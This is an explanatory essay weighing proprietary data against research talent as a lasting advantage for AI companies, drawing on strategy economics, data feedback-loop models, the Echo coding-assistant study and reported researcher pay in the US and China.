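# Data or talent: which gives AI companies a lasting competitive advantage?

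## What makes an advantage last, and how data and talent differ

AI companies build their products from computing hardware, data, the work of skilled people and technical methods. Economists, investors and executives have long argued over whether data or people will keep a company ahead. Some expect companies with proprietary data to win. This is data that a company can use and keep from its rivals, such as a private archive or records of how customers use a product. Others think the scarce resource is researchers who know how to build the best models. Sceptics think both advantages fade quickly unless a company has the computing power and customers to use them.

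The argument covers two different kinds of company. A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the most capable general-purpose models itself. An application company builds a product, such as a research tool for lawyers, mainly on models that someone else trains. The two need different data and hire for different skills, so what is true of a frontier developer may well not be true of an application company.

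### When an advantage lasts

Barney (1991), in *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage*, judged a company's resources by whether they are valuable and rare, and by how easily rivals can imitate them or find a substitute. According to an open textbook from Oregon State University, a resource that is valuable but common only keeps a company level with its rivals, while one that is also rare but easy to copy brings above-normal profit for a while. The advantage lasts only if the resource is also hard to copy and the company is organised to exploit it. Investors call a lasting advantage a moat.

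The profit at stake is rent, which economists define as what a company earns above what it would earn if its rivals had the same resources. *The Cornerstones of Competitive Advantage* (Peteraf, 1993) identifies two ways a company can hold a rare and valuable resource and still earn no rent.

A company can pay too much for the resource that gives it an advantage. Suppose several equally strong companies all see that a location will give its owner an advantage rivals can't copy. They bid against each other until the price matches the expected gain, so the winner earns only an ordinary return. The same could happen with an exclusive archive or a famous researcher if every bidder can see the value. In Peteraf's account, the buyer profits only through foresight or luck.

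A company can also lose its advantage when the resource behind it leaves. Peteraf's example is a brilliant scientist with a Nobel prize, who is extremely rare but unlikely to provide a lasting advantage because he can go to whoever pays most. But if his output depends partly on his particular team, his manager or the company's culture, he is worth more to his present employer than to the next-highest bidder. He and the employer can split the difference, and how they split it depends on bargaining, which theory does not settle.

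Coff (1999), in *When Competitive Advantage Doesn't Lead to Performance*, concluded that a company can have a real advantage that never shows up in its results, because insiders with bargaining power take the extra profit, or rent. Economists call the question of who gets this money appropriation. In AI, it can go to the company, its employees (through pay) or its data suppliers (through fees).

### Putting a value on a lead

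One formula can hold most of these conditions together:

V = (1 − s)π / (r + d)

V is what a lead is worth to the company today. π is the extra profit the lead brings in the first year, before employees or data suppliers are paid their share, s. The discount rate, r, accounts for a dollar next year being worth less than a dollar now, and d is the yearly rate at which rivals erode the lead. This is the standard way to value a stream of payments that shrinks by a fixed proportion every year.

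Suppose, for illustration, that exclusive data brings a company an extra $1 billion in the first year, suppliers take a tenth of it, the gain halves each year, and the discount rate is 10%. The company keeps $900 million in year one, $450 million in year two, $225 million in year three, and so on. The present value of the whole stream is $1.5 billion.

If an exceptional research team also brings in $1 billion, but the researchers take 60% of it in pay and rivals erode only 30% of the lead each year, the company keeps $400 million, then $280 million, then $196 million, and the total is $1 billion. From the fourth year on, the team brings in more each year than the data does, but by then the data has earned most of what it will earn.

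So data wins, on these numbers. It does not take much to turn the result round:

| Invented case (π = $1 billion, r = 0.1) | s | d | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, starting case | 0.1 | 0.5 | $1.5 billion |
| Talent, starting case | 0.6 | 0.3 | $1.0 billion |
| Data, but suppliers charge far more | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.83 billion |
| Data, but rivals catch up faster | 0.1 | 0.9 | $0.9 billion |
| Talent, but staff take a smaller share | 0.3 | 0.3 | $1.75 billion |
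| Talent, but know-how leaks slowly | 0.6 | 0.1 | $2.0 billion |

Any one of the four changes is enough to put talent ahead. So anyone who is sure that data beats talent, or the reverse, is making a claim about s and d, even if only implicitly.

Economists have tried to measure both quantities, though in older and slower industries. *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags* (Pakes and Schankerman, 1984) estimates d indirectly, from patent renewals. In several European countries in the 1930s, patent owners had to pay a yearly fee to keep a patent in force, and a sensible owner would stop once the patent earned less than the fee. Pakes and Schankerman inferred from how quickly owners let their patents lapse that the revenue from an invention fell by about 25% a year, with a plausible range of 18% to 36%. They attributed the decline to newer inventions and to the spread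 of knowledge, partly through scientists changing jobs.

Estimates of how fast R&D loses value vary widely. *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2017) puts the rate at only 1% to 5% a year, with a faster fall in the first two years, based on Australian inventors' own estimates of what their inventions earned. The earlier estimates it collects range from almost nothing to almost 50%. At a discount rate of 10%, a lead that erodes at 3% a year is worth nearly three times as much as one that erodes at 25%. The 50% in the data example is at the very top of the estimates in this literature, and may or may not be right for AI.

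*Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2018) offers a benchmark for s, the share of surplus that employees capture. It examines how pay changes when a company wins a patent. Workers captured roughly 30 cents of every extra dollar of surplus. The share was about twice as high for those who had been at the company since the year of the application, which Kline and colleagues explain by the cost of replacing senior people. A share of 60% for a company's key researchers is therefore not outlandish, although the study covered patenting companies in general, not just AI companies.

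The formula leaves out the price of getting the lead. V is the most a company should pay for a dataset or a team, and if an auction drives the price up to V, the buyer gains nothing. The formula also doesn't explain where π comes from, which depends on how data and people combine with everything else a company has.

### What sets data apart from people

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from the physical difference between rival and nonrival goods. An hour of an accountant's time is rival, because once one client uses it, it is gone. Any number of companies can use the same million labelled images at once without leaving less for anyone else, which makes the images nonrival.

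Nonrivalry gives data unusual economies of scale. In the simplest version of Jones and Tonetti's model, a company's output is D^η × L, where D is its data, L is its labour, and η measures how much data matters. Doubling the labour doubles the output, and doubling the data as well more than doubles it (multiplying it by about 2.14 if η is 0.1). The company can also use the same data in any number of products without buying it again. Society would gain if many companies shared the data, but its owner may hoard it for fear of helping a competitor displace its product.

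Data can be reused at no extra cost, but a rival's copy is as good as the original, so the owner's advantage lasts only as long as it can keep others out. Jones and Tonetti are fairly optimistic about that, because a company can encrypt a big dataset and monitor who uses it, whereas engineers change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, are more doubtful and describe data as only partly excludable, because it is so easy to copy. Much probably depends on where the data is kept, since records that never leave a company's own servers are easier to guard than an archive licensed to several buyers. Data loses value with age, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that it also loses value as access to it spreads.

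A company cannot own its researchers. It pays for their time, they can spend each hour on only one project, and they can resign. Unlike data, researchers can come up with new methods, and they can turn data into ideas. Jones and Tonetti illustrate the difference between data and ideas with a self-driving car. The sensor readings and the recorded actions of expert drivers are data, while the software that steers the car is an idea, meaning a set of instructions for making something.

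Ideas are nonrival too, so when a researcher resigns, the company loses her future work but keeps the methods she developed there. Her next employer may now have those methods as well, except for any tacit knowledge (know-how that people pick up by doing the work and can hardly write down) that was tied to her old team. In the formula, s includes what a company pays to keep its researchers, and d includes the knowledge that leaks out when they leave.

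The formula treats d as fixed, so it leaves out another difference between data and talent. A good team can produce a new lead before the last one is gone, while a dataset that nobody adds to only gets older. Data comes close to matching this only where a product in daily use keeps supplying more of it, which is the idea behind the data feedback loop.

### Why "which matters more" is a question about the margin

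Economists describe how inputs turn into output with a production function. The version that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas propose for AI is

Y = f(K, L, D, A)

where Y is output, K is capital (including computing hardware), L is labour, D is data, and A is technology, including the efficiency of algorithms. They leave the form of f open, since the public evidence cannot yet settle it. Talent enters twice here, as labour today and, through the methods that researchers invent, as a source of A tomorrow.

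The inputs are largely complements, so more of one makes the others more useful. The most advanced models need enormous amounts of both data and computing power. A company can partly substitute computing power for data by generating synthetic data, though Oderinwale and Kazlauskas doubt that this fully replaces varied real-world data for unusual cases and new domains.

When data and labour are complements, it makes little sense to ask which matters more in total. Suppose output is the square root of data times labour, and a company has 100 units of data and 4 of labour. Its output is 20. Removing either input entirely would reduce output to zero, so in that sense all of the output depends on each. But one more unit of labour raises output by about 2.4, while one more unit of data raises it by 0.1. If a unit of each costs the same, the company should hire. If it had 4 units of data and 100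 of labour, it should acquire data instead. It is more useful for a company to ask which input is scarce for it at the moment, and whether its rivals face the same shortage.

### Where data enters a model

Whether data or talent gives the more lasting advantage can depend on the stage of a model's life. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a huge and mostly public collection, and volume matters most. Many developers now add a "mid-training" stage before post-training, which uses much smaller sets of selected material to shape how the model behaves. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents a fully open model, lists the usual post-training steps: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score. Once people start using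 the model, it also produces usage data, the record of what they ask, accept, reject and correct.

Post-training uses far less data than pre-training. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Olmo 3, another open model, used 5.93 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) in pre-training, 150 billion in mid-training and 45 billion in post-training, so the last stage used less than 1% as much data as the first. A company's small but unusual collection of data that would hardly affect pre-training might matter a lot in post-training, where curated data commands premium prices, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas.

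Frontier developers draw on both public and private sources. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, along with datasets from the public platforms GitHub and Hugging Face. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anyone can download Common Crawl, but it is harder to obtain the private datasets or learn the proportions of the mix.

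Even developers who release their models openly tend not to disclose the mix of their training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) checked what developers had disclosed about pre-training in 41 entries for openly released models. They had adequately documented the amount of data in 37 entries, but its make-up by subject in only three. Such secrecy can protect a lead, because rivals who cannot tell what made a model good do not know what to copy, a problem Peteraf calls causal ambiguity. But the developers of Instella-MoE published their data mixtures, code and intermediate versions, and their model still matched or beat others of similar active size, including some whose developers had released only the finished weights. At that scale, at least, keeping the recipe secret gave little protection. Frontier models are far larger, and nobody outside the companies can run the same comparison on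 them.

An application company mostly skips pre-training. It rents a general model and adds instructions, some specialised data and data from customers' use of the product. Wingate, Burns and Barney (the same Barney who set out the test in 1991) think this leaves it with little advantage it can defend. In *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, they imagine several start-ups that all offer a low-cost AI therapist. One may lead at first because it has the best prompt or therapy transcripts. But the products converge because they are all built on much the same models, and the start-up with the best relationships with clinics and patients gains the lasting advantage.

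They reach the same conclusion about AI as a whole, because skilled engineers move between companies too freely and companies will need less and less proprietary data to adapt a model. The argument is strongest for companies that buy AI, since it assumes that everyone can get the same technology. That assumption fits a frontier developer less well, because it makes money by having, for a time, a model that others cannot match. The evidence also dates from the GPT-4 period, when some leading models improved on their predecessors by only a few percentage points on standard tests.

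## The case that proprietary data is the lasting advantage

AI companies train their models on much the same public text and soon learn each other's methods, so their models should grow more alike. On this view, customers will then have less reason to pay extra for any one model, and the profit will go to whoever has data that the others lack.

### Ellison's convergence argument

Larry Ellison, chairman and chief technology officer of the database company Oracle, is a prominent believer in the advantage of proprietary data. In an October 2025 keynote, which Investing.com transcribed as *Oracle at AI World 2025* (2025), he said the leading models are "all trained on all of the data on the Internet" but also need access to privately owned data to "reach their peak value". That December, on Oracle's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, he predicted that running models on private data would be "an even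 larger and more valuable business" than training them on public data.

People often quote a blunter version. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *All LLMs Are Trained on the Same Data*, Ellison said on the December call that the big models are "all basically the same" and are therefore becoming commodities. The transcript of the call doesn't contain this passage, so he may not have said it there.

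Ellison has a commercial interest in this argument. He told the keynote audience that most of the world's high-value data already sits in Oracle databases, and Oracle sells the software that connects it to AI models. His colleague Mark Hura made the same argument at a Paris conference in July 2026, telling companies that their advantage is their own private data, not the model they buy (Dina, *Oracle's Mark Hura*, 2026).

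Slides that Oracle (2025) prepared for financial analysts describe a system in which private data never enters the model's training. The database converts a customer's records into vectors, which are lists of numbers that place records with similar meanings close together. When a salesperson asks which clients are likely to buy again in the next six months, the software finds the relevant records and sends them to the model, which answers using both the records and what it learned in training. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The customer can pick a model from OpenAI, Google, xAI or Meta, and the records stay private.

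If Ellison is right, much of the gain may go to the banks, hospitals and retailers that own the records, and to Oracle for providing access to them. A developer whose model reads a hospital's files to answer a question has not acquired proprietary data. For a lasting advantage, it would need data that it can keep and learn from.

Ellison also offered no measurement of how alike the models are. His premise fits pre-training much better than later training, since frontier developers such as Anthropic also train on private and synthetic data. This weakens the claim that models converge, but not the wider case for data. If leading models still differ, one reason may be that their developers already have data that others lack, though better methods or more computing power could explain the difference just as well.

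### How the feedback loop protects a leader

A company can collect proprietary data through its own product instead of buying it. As Google Maps predicts traffic better, more drivers use it, and their phones supply more traffic data. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models this feedback loop to find out when it keeps a leader ahead.

In the model, an incumbent and an entrant have the same costs and compete on price, period after period. What a customer gets from either product is

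value = b + g(N)

where b is what the product is worth before any learning, N is the number of periods in which the company has already served customers, and g(N) is the value added by what it learned from them. Learning usually has a ceiling, beyond which more data adds nothing. Customers all choose the better offer, so one company wins the whole market in each period. Both may sell below cost to win it, because today's customers supply the data that improves tomorrow's product.

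Hagiu and Wright show that the entrant takes the market, and keeps it, if its b exceeds the incumbent's by at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × (G₀ + δG₁ + δ²G₂ + …)

Here δ is what a dollar next period is worth today. G₀ is the incumbent's current lead in learning. G₁ is what the incumbent's learning would be worth if it served every customer for one more period, minus what the entrant's learning would be worth if the entrant served them all instead. G₂ is the same difference after two more periods, and so on. Δ is a weighted average of these differences and measures how much the data protects the incumbent.

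Suppose that data can add up to $30 per period to the value each customer gets, and that δ is 0.9 (both numbers are invented). The incumbent has learned everything it can from data, and the entrant has learned nothing. If the entrant gains $10 each period, the incumbent's lead shrinks from $30 to $20 to $10 to nothing, and Δ is 0.1 × (30 + 18 + 8.1), or about $5.60. The incumbent's data makes its product $30 better today, but the entrant needs a product only $5.60 better in other respects to take the market, because it can sell cheaply at first and recover the money later.

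If the same $30 of learning takes thirty periods instead of three, Δ rises to about $21.40. Today's lead is the same size in both cases, but the incumbent is much safer when a rival would need a long time to rebuild it. Better methods can cancel the lead. If the entrant could eventually get $40 of value out of the same three periods of data, Δ would fall to about −$2.50, and the entrant would win even if its product started out slightly worse.

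An incumbent is safer in real markets than in this example, for two reasons. First, real start-ups run out of money, while the model sets no limit on the losses an entrant can finance. Second, many AI products are free. Hagiu and Wright note that if the price is fixed at zero, nobody can offer a discount, so customers compare the products as they are today. The entrant in the example would then need a product better by the full $30.

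*The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) simulated two companies that learn from users while competing for them, with reputation affecting which one users choose. Even a small head start in data gave a company substantial market power in the long run.

In *A Model of the Data Economy* (2021), Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp study the loop across a whole economy, treating data as a by-product of ordinary business. A company has to predict the best way to make its product, and each sale gives it data that improves the prediction. Better predictions improve the product and make it profitable to produce more, which generates more data. A company with little data grows slowly at first and may lose money for a while, or even give its product away to collect data. The loop eventually slows because prediction errors cannot fall below zero.

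Farboodi's earlier work with colleagues had a similar structure. As Hagiu and Wright point out, it describes many small companies that take prices as given, and leaves out strategic behaviour. Such models help explain why companies with more data grow faster, but they are less useful for judging whether a leader can hold off a particular rival.

Training data for robots is expensive to get. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) models industries in which machines generate this data as a by-product of their work, so a company has to put machines into service before it can learn from them. How long more experience keeps improving the product is central to this model too.

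### Learning from everyone and learning about one person

Google Maps uses data from each driver to help all the others, which Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning. A Nest thermostat learns when one household likes its rooms warm, which is within-user learning. Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) explains that only across-user learning creates a data network effect, in which a product gets better for everyone as more people use it. Within-user learning makes it harder for each customer to leave, because a rival's product would have to learn their preferences from scratch.

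Hagiu and Wright found that the same Δ determines who wins under across-user and within-user learning, but the winner earns more under across-user learning. In the three-period example, if the two products are otherwise equally good, their formulas give the incumbent a profit of $300 per customer in present value under across-user learning, equivalent to earning the full $30 every period forever. Under within-user learning, it earns only about $56.

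The difference comes from customers' bargaining power. If a customer uses the entrant's thermostat for a while, the entrant learns her habits and its thermostat becomes a better alternative for her. The incumbent has to keep its price low to stop her from trying it. With a traffic app, the entrant learns almost nothing from one driver who switches, so she doesn't have this bargaining power.

This depends on customers thinking ahead. If they consider only the current offer, within-user learning is as profitable as across-user learning. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, suspects that customers may well be short-sighted about these products because they don't see the learning happen.

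Across-user learning protects an incumbent best when each customer's data improves the product for the others and a rival would take years to collect as much. Within-user learning protects it only among existing customers, since a new customer has no history with any product. A product that learns in both ways can be even harder to displace. A customer builds up a history with whichever product she picks, so she wants the one that others will also use and improve. If everyone expects the others to stay with the incumbent, they may all stay, even when a rival would serve them better. Hagiu and Wright think that Google probably benefits from such expectations in search, although users can easily switch to Bing.

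Hagiu's example for AI models is a company that uses a customised version of ChatGPT. The customised model improves as employees use it, without improving the general model. Switching to Anthropic's Claude could mean starting again, unless the company can take its records with it. OpenAI gains a customer who is reluctant to leave, but learns nothing from that customer that would help it win others.

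### Why verified outcomes became the valuable data

The older examples rely on clicks, journeys and thermostat settings. By 2026 the case for data had moved towards records that show whether work was done well. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) give the economic argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AI agents keep making it cheaper to carry out any task whose results can be measured. Checking the results does not get cheaper as quickly, because it takes people's time and some outcomes are slow to appear. Profit therefore moves from doing the work to knowing whether it was done properly.

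They expect "verification-grade ground truth" to be one of the scarce assets that gain value. The term roughly means records reliable enough to judge an agent's work against. An AI system could draft a thousand contracts in a day, but a law firm may need years to find out which clauses fail in court. A firm that already has records of those failures can train and test its system on them, and a rival cannot get them by downloading more of the web.

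People publish the code that works and the contract they signed, but seldom their failed attempts or discarded drafts. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that published material is a small and often biased fraction of what people produce, and that most expert problem-solving stays inside private workflows. An AI product used at work can record some of this problem-solving, including when a professional rejects the model's answer and writes a better one.

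Catalini and colleagues, though, expect the advantage to go to scarce talent as well as scarce data, because somebody has to do the checking. They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn their own judgement into training data, helping to build their replacements. On that account, a company's best data starts out as its employees' tacit knowledge. The argument is a theory about where profit will go, and it needs evidence from companies that have tried to learn from their users' work.

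### What Echo built and measured

Dong and colleagues tried it at Tencent Cloud, where developers use CodeBuddy, a coding assistant that suggests code at the cursor as they type. More than 10,000 people used it each day, making an average of 273 requests each.

The Echo system collects corrections without asking developers for feedback. When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, Echo records the code just before and just after the cursor. It then tracks the code between those two points until the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. Echo treats the final version as what the developer wanted, whether she accepted, edited or ignored the suggestion.

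This raw material needed a lot of cleaning. A second language model cut each sample down to the piece of code that would have been useful at that moment, and further checks removed faulty code, passwords and personal information. For every ten samples that contained code, the team included one in which the right response was to suggest nothing. They also reduced the number of very short and very long completions. They then used 50,000 of these samples to fine-tune a model based on the openly available DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

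| Users | Suggestions accepted | Share of code written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers at Tencent Cloud, over five months | 25.7% to 35.7% | 35.2% to 38.3% |
| External users | 25.0% to 37.6% | 36.1% to 40.6% |

Each case starts with a model trained on ordinary human-written examples. The improvement for external users is good evidence of across-user learning, because data from one company's developers helped people elsewhere with different projects. However, the share of code written by AI rose much less than the acceptance rate. Echo's training also covers when not to make a suggestion, so part of the higher acceptance rate may come from fewer bad suggestions.

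Dong and colleagues claim that this creates a "self-reinforcing Strategic Moat", in which a better model attracts more users, their corrections improve it further, and competitors without those users fall behind. The experiments did not test whether the better model attracted more users, or how quickly a competitor could have matched it.

Some details even count against the claim. The training set stayed at 50,000 samples throughout the five months, and the improvement came from engineers who kept refining how they extracted, cleaned and mixed the data. The result is therefore evidence for the value of skilled people at least as much as for the value of data. A small company could also probably collect 50,000 usable samples within weeks. CodeBuddy handled about 2.7 million requests a day, and a rival with 200 equally active developers would handle more than 50,000 a day, though cleaning would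 remove some of them.

In a separate test, limited to Python, the team increased the data from 30,000 to 200,000 samples and scored the model's output by how closely it matched reference code. Scores rose with a few exceptions and did not level off. This supports the idea that more usage data keeps helping, at least over that range and on an offline test. Dong and colleagues call the supply of such data "inexhaustible", which goes well beyond what a sevenfold increase can show.

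Echo also leaves open whether records of failure are as valuable as their advocates think. It trained the model on the code that developers ended up with and did not use rejected suggestions as examples of what to avoid.

### Where the case is strongest

The case for proprietary data is strongest for application companies whose customers correct the product as part of their job. Coding tools such as Cursor are an example, because a developer accepts or rewrites a suggestion within seconds and the code either runs or fails. In his slides, Hagiu lists search, maps and music as products with strong feedback loops, since people reveal what they want just by using them. He lists credit scoring and venture investing among those with weak loops, because useful signals are hard to collect or arrive slowly.

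Data on outcomes that are slow to appear can still protect a company that already has it. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, so its feedback loop is slow. But a new rival would have to wait just as long, which makes twenty years of loan records hard to rebuild. This is closer to Hagiu and Wright's case where catching up takes thirty periods than to the one where it takes three. Long-established companies with private archives may therefore have a better claim to a data advantage than many AI start-ups.

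Frontier developers are somewhere in between. Their chatbots collect ratings, edits and choices between answers from many people, which the developers can use in post-training. But business customers often insist that their data be kept separate, which limits how much one customer's work can improve the product for others.

A data advantage lasts only if the company can keep the data to itself. Customers may own the records or be free to take them to a competitor, and a regulator could order the company to share them. Hagiu and Wright found that an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data through such an order has less reason to subsidise customers to collect its own. The incumbent can therefore charge more until the order takes effect.

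The data must also keep improving the product in ways that customers notice. Echo's Python test is some evidence that it can, but critics such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argue that returns to data often diminish quickly.

Finally, rivals must have no good substitute for the data. Hagiu doubts this condition most. He points out that a rival can buy data more easily than it can win over another company's users. It can also use public datasets and open models, or get more out of its own data with better algorithms. He thinks truly unique customer data is rare. In an article quoted by Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*, he calls the belief that customer data gives a company an unbeatable edge "usually wrong".

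## The case that talent is the scarcer input

If a rival can make up for missing data with better algorithms, it needs people who can devise them, just as Echo needed Tencent's engineers. Those who put talent first think the same is true across AI. They argue that any company with enough money can buy chips and collect public text, but very few people know how to use them to build a leading model.

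Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, made an early version of this argument in 2008. His career advice, quoted in *Engineering value* (Rock, 2022), was to provide something scarce that complements something cheap and plentiful. Varian said that data was becoming cheap and that the scarce complement was the ability to analyse it. A headhunter recently made much the same point about large models to the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, saying that without the right people, a company wastes its spending on computing power and data. The interview is part of a long article on the Chinese hiring market, which Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) carried as *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* ("From interns on 5,000 yuan a day to pay above 100 million: the frenzied fight for AI talent").

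### What a training recipe contains

According to 36Kr, companies hire researchers for the "recipe" in their heads. Researchers use the word to mean all the choices behind a model.

A team training a model has to choose the data mixture, meaning how much code, mathematics, web text and other material the model trains on. More of one kind can make the model worse at something else. The team also has to balance the model's size against the amount of training text, because on a fixed budget a bigger model has to train on less. It must also choose the order of training, such as when to bring in the best data.

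A recipe also includes ways to rescue a training run that goes wrong. Weeks into a run on thousands of chips, the model's error rate may suddenly jump. The team can wait for it to recover, return to a saved version and skip the data that came just before the jump, or start again with different settings. Each choice can waste a lot of money.

A company can write down and publish much of this, as Instella-MoE's developers did, but judgement is harder to put on paper. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and nobody can afford to test every idea at full size, so the team has to guess which small-scale results will hold. Someone who has watched many runs fail remembers what did not work and will probably guess better, even if she can't fully explain how.

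36Kr compares this with the early semiconductor industry, where patents never captured all the know-how needed to make a working chip. It also cites ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose model team was led by an engineer with long experience, but in search, recommendation and advertising. In 2025 the company brought in Wu Yonghui, a former research vice president at Google DeepMind who had worked on its Gemini models. 36Kr concludes that leading this kind of training takes someone who has done it before. One appointment can't establish that, but it does show that ByteDance valued the experience.

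### How few people can do it

A headhunter called York told 36Kr that only about 200 people in China can lead a large pre-training run. A ByteDance recruiter gave a similar figure, recalling that the company's 2024 list of key researchers to pursue had a few hundred names at most. Neither defined "large", and headhunters make their living recruiting people who are hard to find, so the number is only a rough guide.

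The group of people who can run training on 10,000 chips will probably stay small. People learn this by doing it, and only a few companies have that many chips to spare. Each run also has only a few people in charge. Higher pay can attract more students to AI, but it can't quickly give them this experience.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, defines top talent much more broadly, as anyone who had a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings for machine-learning research. The study traced more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors.

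| Where top researchers work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27% | 41% |
| United States | 46% | 34% |

In 2025, 57% of the researchers had a first degree from China. The share of that group working in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers from other countries, while China had a net loss of 1,729.

These figures are weak evidence of who could lead a frontier run, because conference authors include many students and academics who have never had access to a huge cluster, and frontier developers keep much of their best work private. Still, the figures suggest that people with research ability are fairly plentiful, while experience of training at the largest scale is scarce. If more companies could afford such training, the shortage might ease.

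### Why one researcher can be worth so much

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can lead to huge differences in pay. This happens when customers can't replace one excellent performer with several mediocre ones, and when one person's work can reach a large market at little extra cost. A famous singer can sell a million recordings with about as much effort as it takes to sell a thousand.

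AI research meets both conditions fairly well. Ten average researchers may all miss the flaw that one very good researcher spots. And once she finds a better method, the company can use it on every chip it has.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power for training, and a researcher makes that computing power 2% more productive. The company now gets what would otherwise have cost $10.2 billion, so her work is worth $200 million a year. At a company that spends $100 million, the same improvement is worth only $2 million.

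How much the company should offer her depends on whom it could hire instead. Suppose the next-best candidate would achieve a 1.5% improvement for $1 million a year. Hiring her brings in $50 million more than hiring him, so she is the better choice at any salary up to $51 million, which is 51 times his salary, although she is only a third better at the job. At the company with $100 million of compute, she would be the better choice only at a salary up to $1.5 million.

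The example assumes that extra compute is worth what it costs and that nobody else would have made her discovery. If a colleague would have made it six months later, it is worth $100 million in total, not $200 million a year. Employers also have to make their offer before they know what she will discover.

Still, very high pay for researchers looks less strange next to AI companies' capital spending. Meta expected to spend $115 billion to $135 billion on capital investment in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A researcher on $75 million a year would cost about 0.06% of that. Not all of the spending is for training, but even a tiny improvement in how Meta uses a budget of that size could cover her pay.

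### What companies actually pay

The most famous pay figures date from 2025, when Meta was hiring for its new superintelligence team, and few of them are confirmed. Fortune (2025) cited a Bloomberg report that Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive, would receive $200 million over several years. DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts Meta's largest packages at $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year. The publisher's earlier article, *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, reports that none of the researchers who came from OpenAI was offered $300 million. The packages combined a salary, Meta shares and a one-time signing bonus.

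Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered many of his staff something like $100 million. He was describing a competitor's offers, not pay that anyone received. Meta generally disputed reports of massive signing bonuses and declined to discuss individual packages, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). The largest reported figure, $1.5 billion for Andrew Tulloch of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, is the least certain. He reportedly turned the offer down and later joined Meta, but NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed* reports that the terms he accepted are undisclosed.

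Ordinary pay at Meta was far lower. Fortune reported that research scientists earned $305,000 to $581,000 a year. Research engineers could earn up to $440,000 in base salary, and shares and bonuses could double or triple their total pay.

Meta's regulatory filings do confirm some very large pay awards, but these are for executives. The Standard's *Meta boosts top executives pay with stock options* reports options and extra restricted shares, with the shares worth $170 million in total. The options start to pay out only if Meta's share price rises by about two-thirds from its April 2026 level.

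Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the average cost of an Anthropic employee at $107,000 a month, or nearly $1.3 million a year. Employees also hold options and stock units worth $232.5 billion at the IPO price of $83 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That is about $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, before the cost of exercising the options.

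The $43.9 million is wealth built up over years, and most of it probably reflects the rise in Anthropic's value after it granted the awards. The wealth is also very unevenly distributed, and Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that at least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more. Someone who joined early may have become rich without being more talented than a colleague who joined last year.

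In China, 36Kr's sources describe a steep pyramid:

| Group | Yearly package | In dollars | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| The very top | Over 100 million yuan | Over $14 million | A few per company |
| Well-known researchers | Over 10 million yuan | Over $1.4 million | 10 to 20 per large company |
| Best new graduates | 5 million yuan or more | $700,000 or more | Dozens per company |
| Front-line researchers | 2–3 million yuan | $280,000–$420,000 | The largest group |

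Doctoral interns in key areas could earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, whereas two years earlier they typically earned about 10,000 yuan a month. Packages for graduates are only partly cash. One new ByteDance recruit said his 6 million yuan package included company options, shares linked to its Doubao chatbot business, and bonuses.

A recruiter called Allen described an even hotter market to Tech Planet in November 2026, in an article that Ifeng (凤凰网) carried as *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026). He said that many core researchers at ByteDance, DeepSeek and Kimi's developer now earn 10 million yuan a year in cash and options within three to five years of graduating, and that a DeepSeek researcher open to offers can expect 20 million. These are his impressions, and no company has confirmed them. He also said that employers had become pickier, so average candidates were losing bargaining power even as top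 pay rose.

### Do companies with more AI talent do better?

High pay shows what employers expect from talent. Several studies of US public companies have examined whether talent meets those expectations, but they mostly cover companies that use AI, not frontier developers.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used CVs and job advertisements to estimate the share of each company's staff with AI skills. They then compared the change in that share between 2010 and 2018 with the company's growth. A one-standard-deviation larger increase in that share was associated with 19.5% higher sales, 18.1% higher employment and a 22.3% higher market value.

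Babina and colleagues looked at companies that had long recruited from universities with strong AI research. When demand for AI graduates took off, these companies found it easier to hire them, for reasons that had little to do with the companies' own prospects. They also grew faster. This makes it more likely that the AI staff caused some of the growth, rather than successful companies just hiring more AI staff.

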